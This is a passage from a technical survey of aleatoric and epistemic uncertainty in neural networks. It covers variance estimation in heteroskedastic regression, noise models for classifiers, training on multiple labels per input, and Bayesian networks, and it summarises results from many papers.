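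Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, note that a region can contain enough data to fit a mean but too little to fit a variance. They therefore proposed split training, which alternates between updating the mean with the variance fixed and updating the variance with the mean fixed. They also drew training batches from groups of neighbouring points, so that several labels inform each local variance, and modelled uncertainty about the variance, which turns the Gaussian into a Student-t. In their tests on four datasets, the neighbouring batches and the Student-t improved the likelihood most. Split training alone still estimates the noise from labels that the mean has already fitted, so one cause of the problem remains.

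The usual remedy for memorisation is a penalty on large weights, which favours smoother functions. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, studied what happens when the mean and the variance have separate networks and separate penalties. Their loss is

$$\rho L + (1 - \rho)\left[\gamma \|\theta\|^2 + (1 - \gamma)\|\phi\|^2\right],$$

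where $L$ is the average NLL, $\theta$ contains the weights of the mean network, and $\phi$ contains those of a network that predicts the precision, $1/v$. The number $\rho$ sets the importance of the data relative to the penalties, and $\gamma$ divides the penalty between the two networks. Both lie between 0 and 1, so all possible combinations fit into a square. Wong-Toi and colleagues call this a phase diagram, by analogy with the diagrams that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas, and they describe five regions.

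| Penalties | Mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy on both | Constant | Constant |
| Heavy on the mean, lighter on the precision | Almost flat | Adapts to the errors around the flat mean |
| Very light overall, or almost none on the mean | Passes through the labels | Close to zero |
| Some on the mean, almost none on the precision | Misses many labels | Matches each individual squared error |
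| Balanced | Follows the trend | Follows the noise |

Some of the boundaries are gradual, but the one between the memorised mean and the flat mean is sharp when penalties are weak. A very small penalty on the mean can switch a network from fitting every label to treating nearly all variation as noise.

To check that these regions do not depend on a particular kind of network, Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalised steep slopes instead of large weights. Let $\Lambda = 1/v$ be the precision, $r = \mu - y$ the error, $p$ the density of inputs and $c = (1 - \rho)/\rho$. The best functions must satisfy

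$$\Lambda r = 2c\gamma\,\frac{\Delta \mu}{p}, \qquad r^2 = \frac{1}{\Lambda} + 4c(1 - \gamma)\frac{\Delta \Lambda}{p},$$

where $\Delta$ is the Laplacian, which for a single input is the second derivative. If the precision has no penalty, then $\gamma = 1$ and the second equation becomes $v = r^2$. The predicted variance then copies the squared error at every point. With no penalties at all, $c$ is zero. The first equation requires the error to be zero, while the second requires its square to equal a positive variance, so no solution exists.

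*On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss has no finite minimum without penalties, or with a penalty on only one of the two functions, the mean and the precision. If only the precision is penalized, the mean can pass through all the labels while a constant precision rises without limit, because a constant function is perfectly smooth and incurs no penalty. If only the mean is penalized, it can still pass exactly through one label, and the precision can rise without limit at that point.

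Penalising both is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee a good fit. The balanced region is comparatively narrow, and results varied substantially between repeated runs. Both papers reduce the search for suitable penalties from two numbers to one, and the later paper reports robust calibration on standard datasets and on ClimSim, a large collection of climate simulations. Immer and colleagues avoid the search by choosing a penalty for each layer automatically, using an approximation to the probability of the training data under each choice. The same approximation provides an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

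Another option is to give the variance a prior distribution that discourages extreme values, as in *Variational Variance* (2020). Seitzer and colleagues found that versions of this method matched or beat β-NLL in accuracy on some small datasets, but one version roughly doubled the training time.

Jordahn and colleagues object that tuning penalties is often impractical for large models. They also question whether networks should be kept from fitting their training labels exactly, because very large networks can keep improving on new data after reaching an exact fit. In that case, it is better to let the mean fit as closely as it can and estimate the variance from other data.

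### Losing the features that predict noise

In most networks the mean and variance heads share their earlier layers, so the variance gradient can alter the features that the mean depends on. This happens even in β-NLL with $\beta = 1$. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, call a network faithful if its mean is at least as accurate as that of the same network trained without a variance head. They guarantee this with the loss

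$$L = \tfrac12 (y - \mu)^2 + \tfrac12 \log v(\lfloor z \rfloor) + \frac{(y - \lfloor \mu \rfloor)^2}{2\,v(\lfloor z \rfloor)} ,$$

where $z$ stands for the features that the shared layers produce. Squared error alone trains the shared layers and the mean head. The NLL trains only the variance head, which has to work with whatever features the mean has produced. From the same starting weights and the same random choices, every update to the mean is identical to an update under squared error, so the final mean is identical too.

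The method removes the factor $1/v$ from the mean's gradient and keeps the variance gradient out of the shared layers. On naval propulsion data, a mean-only network had an error of 0.025, while one trained with the ordinary NLL had an error of 0.533. Removing the factor alone gave 0.207, and blocking the variance gradient alone gave 0.581. Both changes together brought the error back to 0.025.

Stirn and colleagues report that their faithful network won or tied on log-likelihood on all 11 standard datasets, but they excluded every method whose mean predictions were significantly worse than those of the mean-only network. On the Boston housing data, the faithful network counts as the winner with an average log-likelihood of −17.4 because the network trained with the ordinary NLL, which scored −2.0, was excluded.

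They also showed that a faithful network can separate noise from the model's own error when clean labels are available. They trained one network on images of handwritten digits and another on the same images with added noise, then subtracted the first predicted variance from the second. Because both variances included the model's own error, the subtraction largely cancelled it and recovered the pattern of the added noise.

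A faithful network's mean can never be better than a mean-only network's, even where down-weighting noisy points would help. In predicting how well CRISPR-Cas13 guide molecules silence genes, β-NLL with $\beta = 0.5$ had an error of 0.272, compared with 0.279 for both the mean-only and faithful networks.

More seriously, features learned for the mean may be useless for the variance. Jordahn and colleagues give the example $y = a x_1 + b x_2^2 \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is zero-mean random noise. The mean depends only on $x_1$ and the variance only on $x_2$, so a network trained to predict the mean can discard $x_2$.

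Immer and colleagues built an image task of this kind. They rotated pictures of handwritten digits by up to 90 degrees in either direction and trained a network to predict the angle. The noise in the labels had a standard deviation of $11c + 1$ degrees, where $c$ is the digit, so it ranged from 1 degree for a 0 to 100 degrees for a 9. The network needs to recognise the digit to predict the noise, but not to predict the mean. After training, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the digit from the last layer.

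| Training method | Digit accuracy from the last layer |
|---|---|
| Mean only | 52.2% |
| Faithful | 51.3% |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 69.3% |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 71.6% |
| Natural parameters with automatic penalties | 76.8% |

The faithful network retained no more information about the digit than a network with no variance head. The test is indirect because it measures how well a linear classifier can identify the digit from one layer, not the quality of the variance estimates. Earlier layers might still contain the missing information.

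### Variance heads fitted on held-out data

The method of Jordahn and colleagues uses those earlier layers. They train a network for the mean alone, freeze it, and fit a small variance head to each of several layers, using data that the network has not trained on. If $z_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$, the head computes

$$v_l(x) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,w_l \cdot z_l(x)}\right),$$

and only the weights $w_l$ change during fitting, which minimizes the Gaussian NLL. The final prediction is an equal mixture of Gaussians, one per layer, which share the same mean and differ in variance.

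Jordahn and colleagues fit the variance to errors on held-out data. These errors do not shrink when the network memorises its training labels, so the variance does not collapse. The mean is already fixed, so fitting the variance cannot harm it. Their procedure resembles the second phase of Nix and Weigend's training, but it uses many layers of a deep network, restricts the heads to linear functions, and leaves out the final phase of joint training.

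Their main test used QM9, a dataset of small molecules and their calculated properties, with 110,000 molecules for training, 10,000 held out and 10,381 for testing. They compared the held-out heads with networks that learned mean and variance together. They multiplied each competing network's variances by one constant, chosen on the held-out data, to make the comparison fair. The table gives test NLLs (lower is better) for six of the ten QM9 properties and two other datasets.

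| Target | Constant variance | Ordinary NLL | β-NLL | Faithful | Held-out heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisability | −0.41 | −1.36 | **−1.40** | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| Highest occupied orbital energy | −1.69 | −1.94 | −1.92 | −1.72 | **−1.96** |
| Orbital energy gap | −1.29 | −1.42 | −1.43 | −1.34 | **−1.48** |
| Zero-point energy | −4.15 | −4.81 | −4.95 | −4.12 | **−4.97** |
| Internal energy at absolute zero | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.86 | −2.32 | **−3.46** |
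| Free energy | −2.74 | −2.84 | −2.90 | −1.48 | **−3.16** |
| Age from a photograph | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.60 | **3.25** |
| California house prices | 0.66 | 0.55 | **0.43** | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The held-out heads had the best average on nine of the ten QM9 properties, though some margins were tiny. They probably did worse on polarisability because they inherited a poor mean. The squared-error network's average error there was 0.077, compared with 0.043 for β-NLL, and this error varied widely between runs. The faithful networks often did worse than a constant variance, as one would expect if their last layer lacked the features needed to predict the errors.

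Further tests suggest that the information is usually still in the last layer, but in a form that a linear head cannot use. Across all 13 targets, linear heads did better on the best intermediate layer than on the last one. When Jordahn and colleagues put a small nonlinear network on the last layer, it closed the gap completely on ten targets and partly on one. It failed to close the gap on the other two, one of them the age dataset, where the information may have been lost. The nonlinear heads failed badly without a well-chosen weight penalty.

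The method needs little data. For one of the QM9 energies, 200 held-out molecules were enough to beat the jointly trained networks. It also works on models that would take too much compute to retrain. UMA and AllScAIP are large networks that predict molecular energies, each trained on 100 million molecules from the OMol25 dataset. Replacing a constant variance with a variance head fitted on 10,000 held-out molecules reduced the NLL from 0.29 to −1.36 for UMA and from −0.35 to −1.94 for AllScAIP. Once the layer outputs were stored, the fitting took about an hour on one processor core.

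Jordahn and colleagues describe the predicted variance as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, but like any learned variance, it includes the network's own errors. The labels in these chemistry datasets come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which give nearly the same number when repeated for the same molecule, so almost all of the predicted variance must be model error. The tests show that the heads predict the size of errors well, but not that they measure noise.

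The intervals were also somewhat too wide, as the nominal 80% intervals contained 89% of outcomes on average over the 13 targets. The variance did not rise reliably on unfamiliar molecules either. For the internal energy at absolute zero, the held-out heads gave a molecule from a different dataset a higher variance than a QM9 molecule 71% of the time, compared with 91% for the ordinary NLL. For the orbital energy gap, the held-out heads did better, with 89% compared with 70% for the ordinary NLL.

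### Whether to change the training at all

The same experiments give reason to doubt that the ordinary NLL often makes the predicted mean less accurate. Its average error was 5% lower than that of squared-error training for the highest occupied orbital energy and 7% higher for one of the internal energies. Jordahn and colleagues trained every network until its mean stopped improving on held-out data. With this stopping rule, most of the older methods did well once their variances had been rescaled.

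Before rescaling, their variances were far too small. For one orbital energy, the ordinary NLL network had a test NLL of 212, which fell to −2.28 after rescaling. If the squared errors average $k$ times the predicted variance, the best constant correction lowers the NLL by $\tfrac12(k - 1 - \log k)$, so a fall of 214 implies that $k$ was about 440. A single constant corrected most of this error because the network still tended to give larger variances to the molecules with larger errors. Rescaling made much less difference on the two tabular datasets, probably because training stopped before the networks had memorised the training labels.

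Jordahn and colleagues suggest that some earlier reports of poor means came from stopping training too early. As the variance collapses, the NLL on held-out data can start to rise while the mean is still improving. Stopping at the lowest held-out NLL then leaves the mean undertrained, and researchers may wrongly attribute the poor fit to the gradients. Jordahn and colleagues did not test this explanation on the earlier experiments, and it cannot account for the sine example, where Seitzer and colleagues trained for 10 million updates. Network size may explain the difference, since Seitzer and colleagues also saw better fits with larger networks.

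For a large network whose mean prediction has converged, fitting variance heads on held-out data is a sensible first choice. If the network already has a variance head, rescaling its output is even simpler. Both methods leave the mean unchanged and need only a modest amount of extra data.

Changing the training makes more sense when the noise depends on features that the mean does not need, because any layer may then discard them. It can also help when noise levels differ greatly between inputs. In the rotated-digit task, a label for a 9 has 10,000 times the noise variance of a label for a 0, so under squared error the noisiest labels dominate the fit of the mean. Fitting a variance head afterwards cannot give the mean the benefit of down-weighting those labels.

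## Noise models for classification and training on several labels per input

Unlike a regression network, a classifier needs no extra output to report noise, because its basic output is already a distribution. The network computes one raw score $f_k$ per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities,

$$q_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}} .$$

If training minimises the NLL, these probabilities estimate $p(y \mid x)$ and their entropy estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal remark that, technically, every classification task has input-dependent uncertainty. A richer noise model or more labels for each input can improve the estimate.

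### Overconfidence from single labels

If the recorded class is $c$, the derivative of the NLL with respect to logit $k$ is $q_k - 1$ for $k = c$ and $q_k$ for every other class. Its average over the true label distribution is $q_k - p_k$, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. But for a memorised image with a single label, the derivative is zero only at $q_c = 1$. This requires an infinite gap between logit $c$ and the others, so training keeps widening the gap.

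If the recorded label of the blurred photograph is "wolf" and the network learns to assign that label a probability of 99%, its expected NLL on a new annotator's label is 2.67 bits. It would be 0.97 bits if the network predicted the true probabilities.

Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2021), in *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification*, trained a standard classifier on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. When they extended training from 90 passes through the data to 270, accuracy on held-out images barely changed, from 76.5% to 76.7%, but the NLL worsened from 0.98 to 1.08. The network's predicted probabilities had become worse, as one would expect from growing overconfidence.

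### Gaussian noise on the logits

Kendall and Gal add a second output per class, so that the network predicts a mean $f_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for each logit. Training then takes four steps:

1. Draw $T$ vectors of standard Gaussian noise, $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_T$.
2. Form the noisy logits $f + \sigma \odot \epsilon_t$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.
3. Apply the softmax to each noisy vector and average the resulting probabilities.
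4. Take minus the logarithm of the average probability of the recorded class $c$:

$$L = -\log \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{softmax}(f + \sigma \odot \epsilon_t)_c .$$

The sampling approximates an integral with no known closed form. It takes little compute, because the network runs once per image and only the last step repeats for each sample. With few samples, the loss is slightly too high on average because the logarithm is concave.

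The purpose is the same loss attenuation as in regression. Write $s_{t,k}$ for the probability of class $k$ in draw $t$. The derivative is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_k} = \sum_t w_t \left(s_{t,k} - 1_{k=c}\right), \qquad w_t = \frac{s_{t,c}}{\sum_{t'} s_{t',c}} ,$$

where $1_{k=c}$ is 1 for the recorded class and 0 otherwise. The draws that happened to favour the recorded label get the most weight, and in those draws the error is small. Suppose the logit for "dog" is 4 higher than the logit for "wolf", but the label is "wolf". Without noise, the derivative has size 0.98. If the gap between the logits has a standard deviation of 4, it falls to 0.33, so the contradictory label pulls only a third as hard.

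The noise changes how the network learns, but not which distributions it can express at a given input, because a softmax can already produce any set of nonzero probabilities. Labels also can't determine how large the noise is. In the example, a gap of 4 with a standard deviation of 4 gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, and so does a gap of 1.51 with no noise, so no number of further labels for that input could distinguish the two. With $K$ classes, the network outputs $2K$ numbers, but the label distribution fixes only $K - 1$. Regression is different because both the centre and the spread of measured outcomes can be observed.

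In practice, the split between mean and variance depends on the architecture, the penalties and the starting weights. The entropy of the averaged probabilities is therefore a better measure of aleatoric uncertainty than $\sigma$. Treating the sampled probability vectors as a second-order distribution would also be a mistake, because the entropy decomposition would then count the variation among them as epistemic uncertainty, even though its size is partly arbitrary.

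A different training signal can determine both quantities. In *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023) map each image to a distribution on a sphere, with a centre and a concentration, and train on which images belong together. They prove that the loss recovers the true centre and concentration of every image, up to a rotation of the whole sphere. The proof assumes that the true distributions have a particular single-peaked shape and that a fixed constant governs how close matching images are. This constant sets a scale that class labels do not provide.

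Kendall and Gal's noise model brought modest gains in labelling images pixel by pixel. The score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, rose from 67.1 to 67.4 on street scenes and from 36.5 to 37.1 on indoor scenes. The uncertainty was highest at object edges and for distant objects, where ambiguity is plausible. But when Kendall and Gal ran the street-scene network on indoor photographs, its average aleatoric entropy rose from 0.111 to 0.264, so a high value can also come from an unfamiliar input.

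### Correlated noise between classes

HET, the method of Collier and colleagues, models labels the way economists model consumer choices. Each class has a utility for the image, $u_j = \mu_j(x) + \epsilon_j$, and the recorded label is the class with the highest utility. If the $\epsilon_j$ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, the probability that class $c$ has the highest utility is exactly its softmax probability computed from the $\mu_j$. An ordinary softmax classifier therefore already contains a noise model, in which the noise is independent across classes and has the same distribution for each. Collier and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because a photograph of a dog may leave the breed in doubt but not whether the animal is an elephant.

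HET gives the noise a Gaussian distribution whose covariance matrix $\Sigma(x)$ depends on the image. The variance that matters for a choice between two classes is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j) = \Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\Sigma_{ij} ,$$

so a negative covariance makes the order of the two classes less certain. With a positive one, they tend to rise and fall together against the rest.

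For 21,843 classes, a full covariance matrix would have nearly 240 million distinct entries per image, so HET uses the low-rank form $\Sigma = VV^\top + \mathrm{diag}(d^2)$, where $V$ has one row per class and only 15 or 50 columns. Each column represents noise shared by many classes, and $d$ adds independent noise for each class. In the largest case, computing $V$ from the image would still take 2.2 billion weights, so Collier and colleagues use the same $V$ for all images and only rescale its rows by factors computed from each image, which takes about 45 million weights.

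Picking the class with the highest utility gives no usable gradient, so HET applies a softmax to $u/\tau$. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ approximates the assumed process more closely but makes the gradients noisier. HET was tested on JFT, a collection of 300 million images with automatically collected labels, of which an estimated 20% are noisy. Independent Gaussian noise with $\tau = 1$, which is Kendall and Gal's model, had an average precision of 63.1%, the same as a standard classifier. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.15 raised this to 64.1%, and correlated noise raised it to 64.7%.

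The ImageNet results show the effect of each part of the noise model:

| Noise model | Accuracy, 90 passes | Accuracy, 270 passes | NLL, 90 passes | NLL, 270 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax only | 76.5% | 76.7% | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Independent Gaussian | 78.3% | 78.7% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Correlated Gaussian (HET) | 78.5% | 79.3% | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Most of the improvement came from the independent noise. The NLL still worsened with longer training under every model, so the noise models reduce overfitting to single labels but do not eliminate it. On WebVision, whose labels come from text near images on the web, HET raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.6% and lowered the NLL from 1.03 to 0.98.

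The largest learned covariances linked classes that people would confuse or that appear together, such as partridge and ruffed grouse (−0.46), or Welsh springer spaniel and Blenheim spaniel (0.28). This is encouraging, but labels constrain a covariance matrix even less than they constrain separate variances. Accuracy and NLL also don't measure how well the predicted entropy matches the disagreement between annotators on each image.

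The number of extra weights in HET grows with the number of classes. HET-XL, from Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers*, adds the noise one layer earlier. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of $D$ features that the final weight matrix $W$ turns into logits, the noisy logits are

$$W^\top\left(\phi(x) + \epsilon'(x)\right), \qquad \epsilon'(x) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma'(x)) .$$

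The logits then have covariance $W^\top \Sigma' W$, so classes with similar weights receive similar noise. The number of extra weights depends on $D$, which is 1,024 or 2,048 in their networks, and not on the number of classes. The table gives the share of images whose top prediction was correct, using the same type of network throughout.

| Dataset | Softmax only | HET | HET-XL | Extra weights, HET | Extra weights, HET-XL |
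|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFT, 300 million images | 42.9% | 44.4% | 46.7% | 75.9 million | 8.5 million |
| ImageNet-21k | 46.1% | 47.5% | 48.6% | 90.6 million | 8.5 million |
| JFT, 4 billion images | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.7% | 122.8 million | 8.4 million |

HET-XL also learns the temperature during training. This works because the networks have little chance to overfit when they pass over such large datasets only a few times. Collier and colleagues found it less useful in other settings. On the smaller JFT dataset, learning the temperature accounted for 0.7 of the 2.3 percentage points by which HET-XL beat HET. With a vision transformer on ImageNet-21k, HET-XL's accuracy was 0.2 percentage points higher than that of a plain softmax, but its NLL was slightly worse (5.78 against 5.72).

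Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PLEX*, found that adding the HET layer only when fine-tuning a pretrained network on ImageNet worked about as well as using it from the start.

### Errors that depend on the image or on the class

A label-confusion matrix is another common noise model, and it rests on a different assumption. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an annotator records class $j$ when the true class is $i$. If the network gives the true classes probabilities $\pi_i$, the recorded labels have probabilities

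$$q_j = \sum_i \pi_i T_{ij} .$$

This model assumes that each image has one true class and that annotators mislabel all images of that class at the same rates, so a sharp photograph of a wolf and a blurred one must have the same error rate. HET assumes that errors depend on the image, so the rate can be higher for the blurred photograph. The matrix is better suited to errors with causes outside the image, such as a labelling form with two easily confused buttons.

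Labels alone don't separate the parts of this model either. If 60% of an image's labels are "wolf" and 40% are "dog", the animal may be unambiguously a wolf that annotators mislabel 40% of the time, or the annotators may make no errors and the image may leave the class uncertain. Choosing between these explanations requires extra information, such as verified labels. Both explanations involve aleatoric uncertainty about the next recorded label, but only the second involves uncertainty about the animal's class.

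### Soft labels

If several people label each image, the simplest use of their answers is soft-label training. The target is the share $\hat p_k$ of annotators who chose class $k$, and the loss is

$$L = -\sum_k \hat p_k \log q_k .$$

This loss is the average of the ordinary NLL over the individual labels, so it has the same ideal solution as single-label training. It helps when data is finite, because a network that memorises the target for the blurred photograph outputs probabilities near (0.6, 0.4) instead of certainty in one class.

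The accuracy of a soft label depends on the number of annotators. With 50 independent labels, the observed share of "wolf" has a standard error of 7 percentage points. With two labels, the annotators agree 52% of the time, and the soft label then shows no uncertainty. The average entropy of a two-person soft label for this photograph is 0.48 bits, about half the true entropy of 0.97 bits. Memorising soft labels from a few people therefore still leads to overconfidence, though less than memorising single labels.

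A network trained on soft labels also outputs a single probability vector, which still can't show whether each image in a group was ambiguous. The labels contain that information, but the loss discards it.

### What two labels reveal

The two groups of X-rays have an exact counterpart in two bags of coins that all look alike. In the first bag, every coin is fair. In the second, half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Single flips come up heads half the time with either bag, but flipping each coin twice separates the bags:

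| Result of two flips | Fair coins | Two-headed and two-tailed coins |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |
| Two tails | 25% | 50% |

Let $\theta$ be the probability of heads for a randomly chosen coin. Single flips reveal only its average, $\mathbb{E}[\theta]$. Two independent flips of one coin both give heads with probability $\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]$, so pairs also reveal the variance,

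$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta) = P(\text{two heads}) - P(\text{heads})^2 .$$

This is 0 for the fair coins and $1/4$ for the others. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of a single flip is $1/4$ for both bags. It is the sum of an aleatoric part, $\mathbb{E}[\theta(1 - \theta)]$, and an epistemic part, $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$. The aleatoric part equals half the probability that two flips differ.

Estimating measurement noise by comparing readings at neighbouring inputs relies on the same idea. When two independent readings at the same input are subtracted, the true mean cancels completely, so half their squared difference equals the noise variance on average, unaffected by the network's errors.

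### Predicting pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) turn the coin argument into a training method in *Experts Don't Cheat*. The network predicts the joint probability of two independent labels for the same input, and the loss is the usual NLL, $-\log q(y_1, y_2 \mid x)$. They compare the network to a student who may look at another person's answer before giving one. A student who knows the subject gains nothing by looking. Similarly, if the network has learned the true probabilities, seeing the first label doesn't change its prediction of the second.

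The amount by which the first label changes the second prediction gives a variance for each class,

$$V(y \mid x) = q(y)\left[q(y_2 = y \mid y_1 = y) - q(y)\right] .$$

For the fair coins, this is $0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.5) = 0$. For the second bag, a first head guarantees another, so it is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the pair predictions are calibrated, $V$ equals the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true one, over the inputs that the network treats alike. The proof doesn't assume any form for the true probabilities. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction $\beta$ of these inputs have a gap of $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ or more. With $V = 0.0005$, for example, the prediction is within 0.1 of the true probability for at least 95% of them.

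Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, where more than 50 people labelled each of 10,000 small photographs. After pretraining on a related dataset, the networks trained on half of these images and predicted label shares for the other half. In a harder version, they scrambled the centre of each image and added classes that made the labels more random. The table compares each method's average estimated variance with its actual squared error, both summed over classes.

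| Method | Estimated | Actual | Estimated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network (Dirichlet output) | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with a distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate did not change on the harder task, although its error nearly tripled. Its members shared the same weakness, so they agreed even though they were wrong. The other methods received the same pairs as separate examples, so pair prediction had no advantage in data. On this small dataset, the pair-prediction networks sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which are impossible for calibrated predictions. Johnson and colleagues added a penalty to discourage these.

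A classifier can output a probability for every pair of classes, but there are too many possible sentences for a language model to do the same, so it can instead predict a second answer given the first. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on questions about the digits of $\pi$, with randomly chosen true statements as answers, such as "That's an even number". An answer can have low probability because the model hasn't learned the digit or because there are many ways to phrase a true reply. The ratio $q(y)/q(y_2 = y \mid y_1 = y)$ separates these cases, since it is 1 when giving the model $y$ as the first answer doesn't make $y$ more likely as the second. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, "Sure, that's six" scored 0.25.

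In theory, the share of false answers is at most 1 minus the average of this ratio. The bound usually held in tests with 120 sampled answers for each of the first 3,000 digits. But some ratios exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed answers had ratios of 10,000 or more.

### More than two labels

Pairs of labels determine the mean and variance of $\theta$ but not its whole distribution. Suppose half the coins in one bag are fair, a quarter have two heads and a quarter have two tails. In a second bag, half the coins land heads 85.4% of the time and the other half 14.6% of the time. The results of two or three flips per coin have the same distribution for both bags, yet the average entropy per coin is 0.50 bits in the first bag and 0.60 bits in the second. Four flips per coin are needed to distinguish the bags, and even then the difference is small, with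 four heads occurring in 28.1% of cases for the first bag and 26.6% for the second.

Ahdritz and colleagues generalise pair prediction to $k$ independent labels per input, which they call a $k$-snapshot. The network predicts how often each possible tally of the $k$ labels will occur. One method treats every tally as a class and trains the network by minimising the NLL. The other starts from an ordinary classifier, groups inputs with similar outputs, and records the tallies that occur in each group of a separate calibration set. Each tally divided by $k$ is then a candidate probability vector in a second-order distribution.

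With few labels, this reading of the tallies understates the noise, for the same reason as two-person soft labels do. For a bag of fair coins, the average entropy of the tallies is 0.50 bits with two flips and 0.92 with ten, when the true value is 1. The guarantee reflects this. If the predicted tallies are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, the second-order distribution is within

$$\varepsilon + \frac{K}{2\sqrt{k}}$$

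of the true mixture for $K$ classes. The distance here is the average amount by which one would have to move the candidate vectors, summing the changes over classes, and it can never exceed 2. For ten classes and two labels, the bound is 3.5 even with perfect predictions, so it promises nothing.

For two classes, $k$ labels per input determine the averages of $\theta, \theta^2, \dots, \theta^k$. Two labels are therefore enough to estimate aleatoric uncertainty measured as $4\theta(1 - \theta)$, which is twice the probability that the labels differ. Shannon entropy is not a polynomial in $\theta$, so estimating it closely takes more labels. All of these guarantees concern the average over a group of inputs that receive the same prediction. A group that mixes clear and ambiguous images gets one aleatoric estimate, which may be wrong for every image in it.

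On CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues sorted images into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence. The error of the aleatoric estimate fell as the number of labels per image, $k$, grew, and using more than two labels clearly helped. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed ordinary objects that people still recognised despite odd angles or tight crops. The images with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or otherwise ambiguous.

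### The cost of repeated labels and the need for independence

There are $\binom{k + K - 1}{K - 1}$ possible tallies, and Ahdritz and colleagues' bound on the data needed grows in proportion to this number. The table applies their formula for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

| Classes | Labels per input | Possible tallies | Sufficient snapshots per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1,015 |
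| 2 | 5 | 6 | 1,431 |
| 10 | 2 | 55 | 8,224 |
| 10 | 5 | 2,002 | About 278,000 |

These numbers suffice in the worst case, and real data may need far fewer. The CIFAR-10H experiment had only about 50 calibration images per group on average. Even so, the growth makes large $k$ impractical with many classes. With a fixed budget, each extra label for an old input also means one fewer new input, and Ahdritz and colleagues leave the best balance as an open question.

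A larger labeling budget doesn't help if the labels are not independent given the input. Suppose every X-ray in a group is ambiguous, but the second doctor copies the first half the time. The two then disagree on 25% of scans instead of 50%, and the method counts half of the aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic. Annotators can also make the same errors without copying each other. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) models the choices of similar experts with a single shared noise variable. The model was tested on 20,426 expert predictions for 1,560 images.

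Independent labels are easiest to get from a large network, because one can sample its output repeatedly for the same input. These labels reflect the network's distribution, which may differ from the real-world one. Some outcomes cannot be repeated, and Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which occur only once per patient.

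## Bayesian networks and ensembles with a noise model

A single network with a noise model estimates how much outcomes vary, but not how reliable that estimate is. Bayesian networks and ensembles average the predictions of many networks, each with its own noise model, and use the disagreement between them to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

### The posterior over weights

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$. It is usually a Gaussian centred on zero. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood of the training data $D$ to give the posterior,

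$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_n p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta).$$

The negative logarithm of the posterior is the total NLL plus a penalty on large weights, apart from a constant. Ordinary training with such a penalty therefore looks for one setting of the weights with high posterior density, while a Bayesian prediction averages over all settings:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta .$$

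In the integral, the likelihood $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ is the noise model, for example a Gaussian with a predicted variance. It represents aleatoric uncertainty by describing how outcomes would vary if $\theta$ were correct. The posterior describes which weights remain plausible, and its spread represents epistemic uncertainty. If the likelihood fixes the noise at the wrong level, averaging over weights does not correct it.

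The integral has no closed form for a neural network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate practical method, moves through the space of weights and samples them in proportion to their posterior probability. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) applied it to a small image classifier, which took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. Most researchers use substitutes that need less computation.

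Monte Carlo dropout is one of these. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Most networks then use all their units for prediction, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off, runs the same input many times, and treats the results as the outputs of different networks. Kendall and Gal interpret this as approximating the posterior with a simple distribution, a mixture of two narrow Gaussians with one centred on zero. They note that 50 runs often make prediction 50 times slower, while a variance head adds almost no computation.

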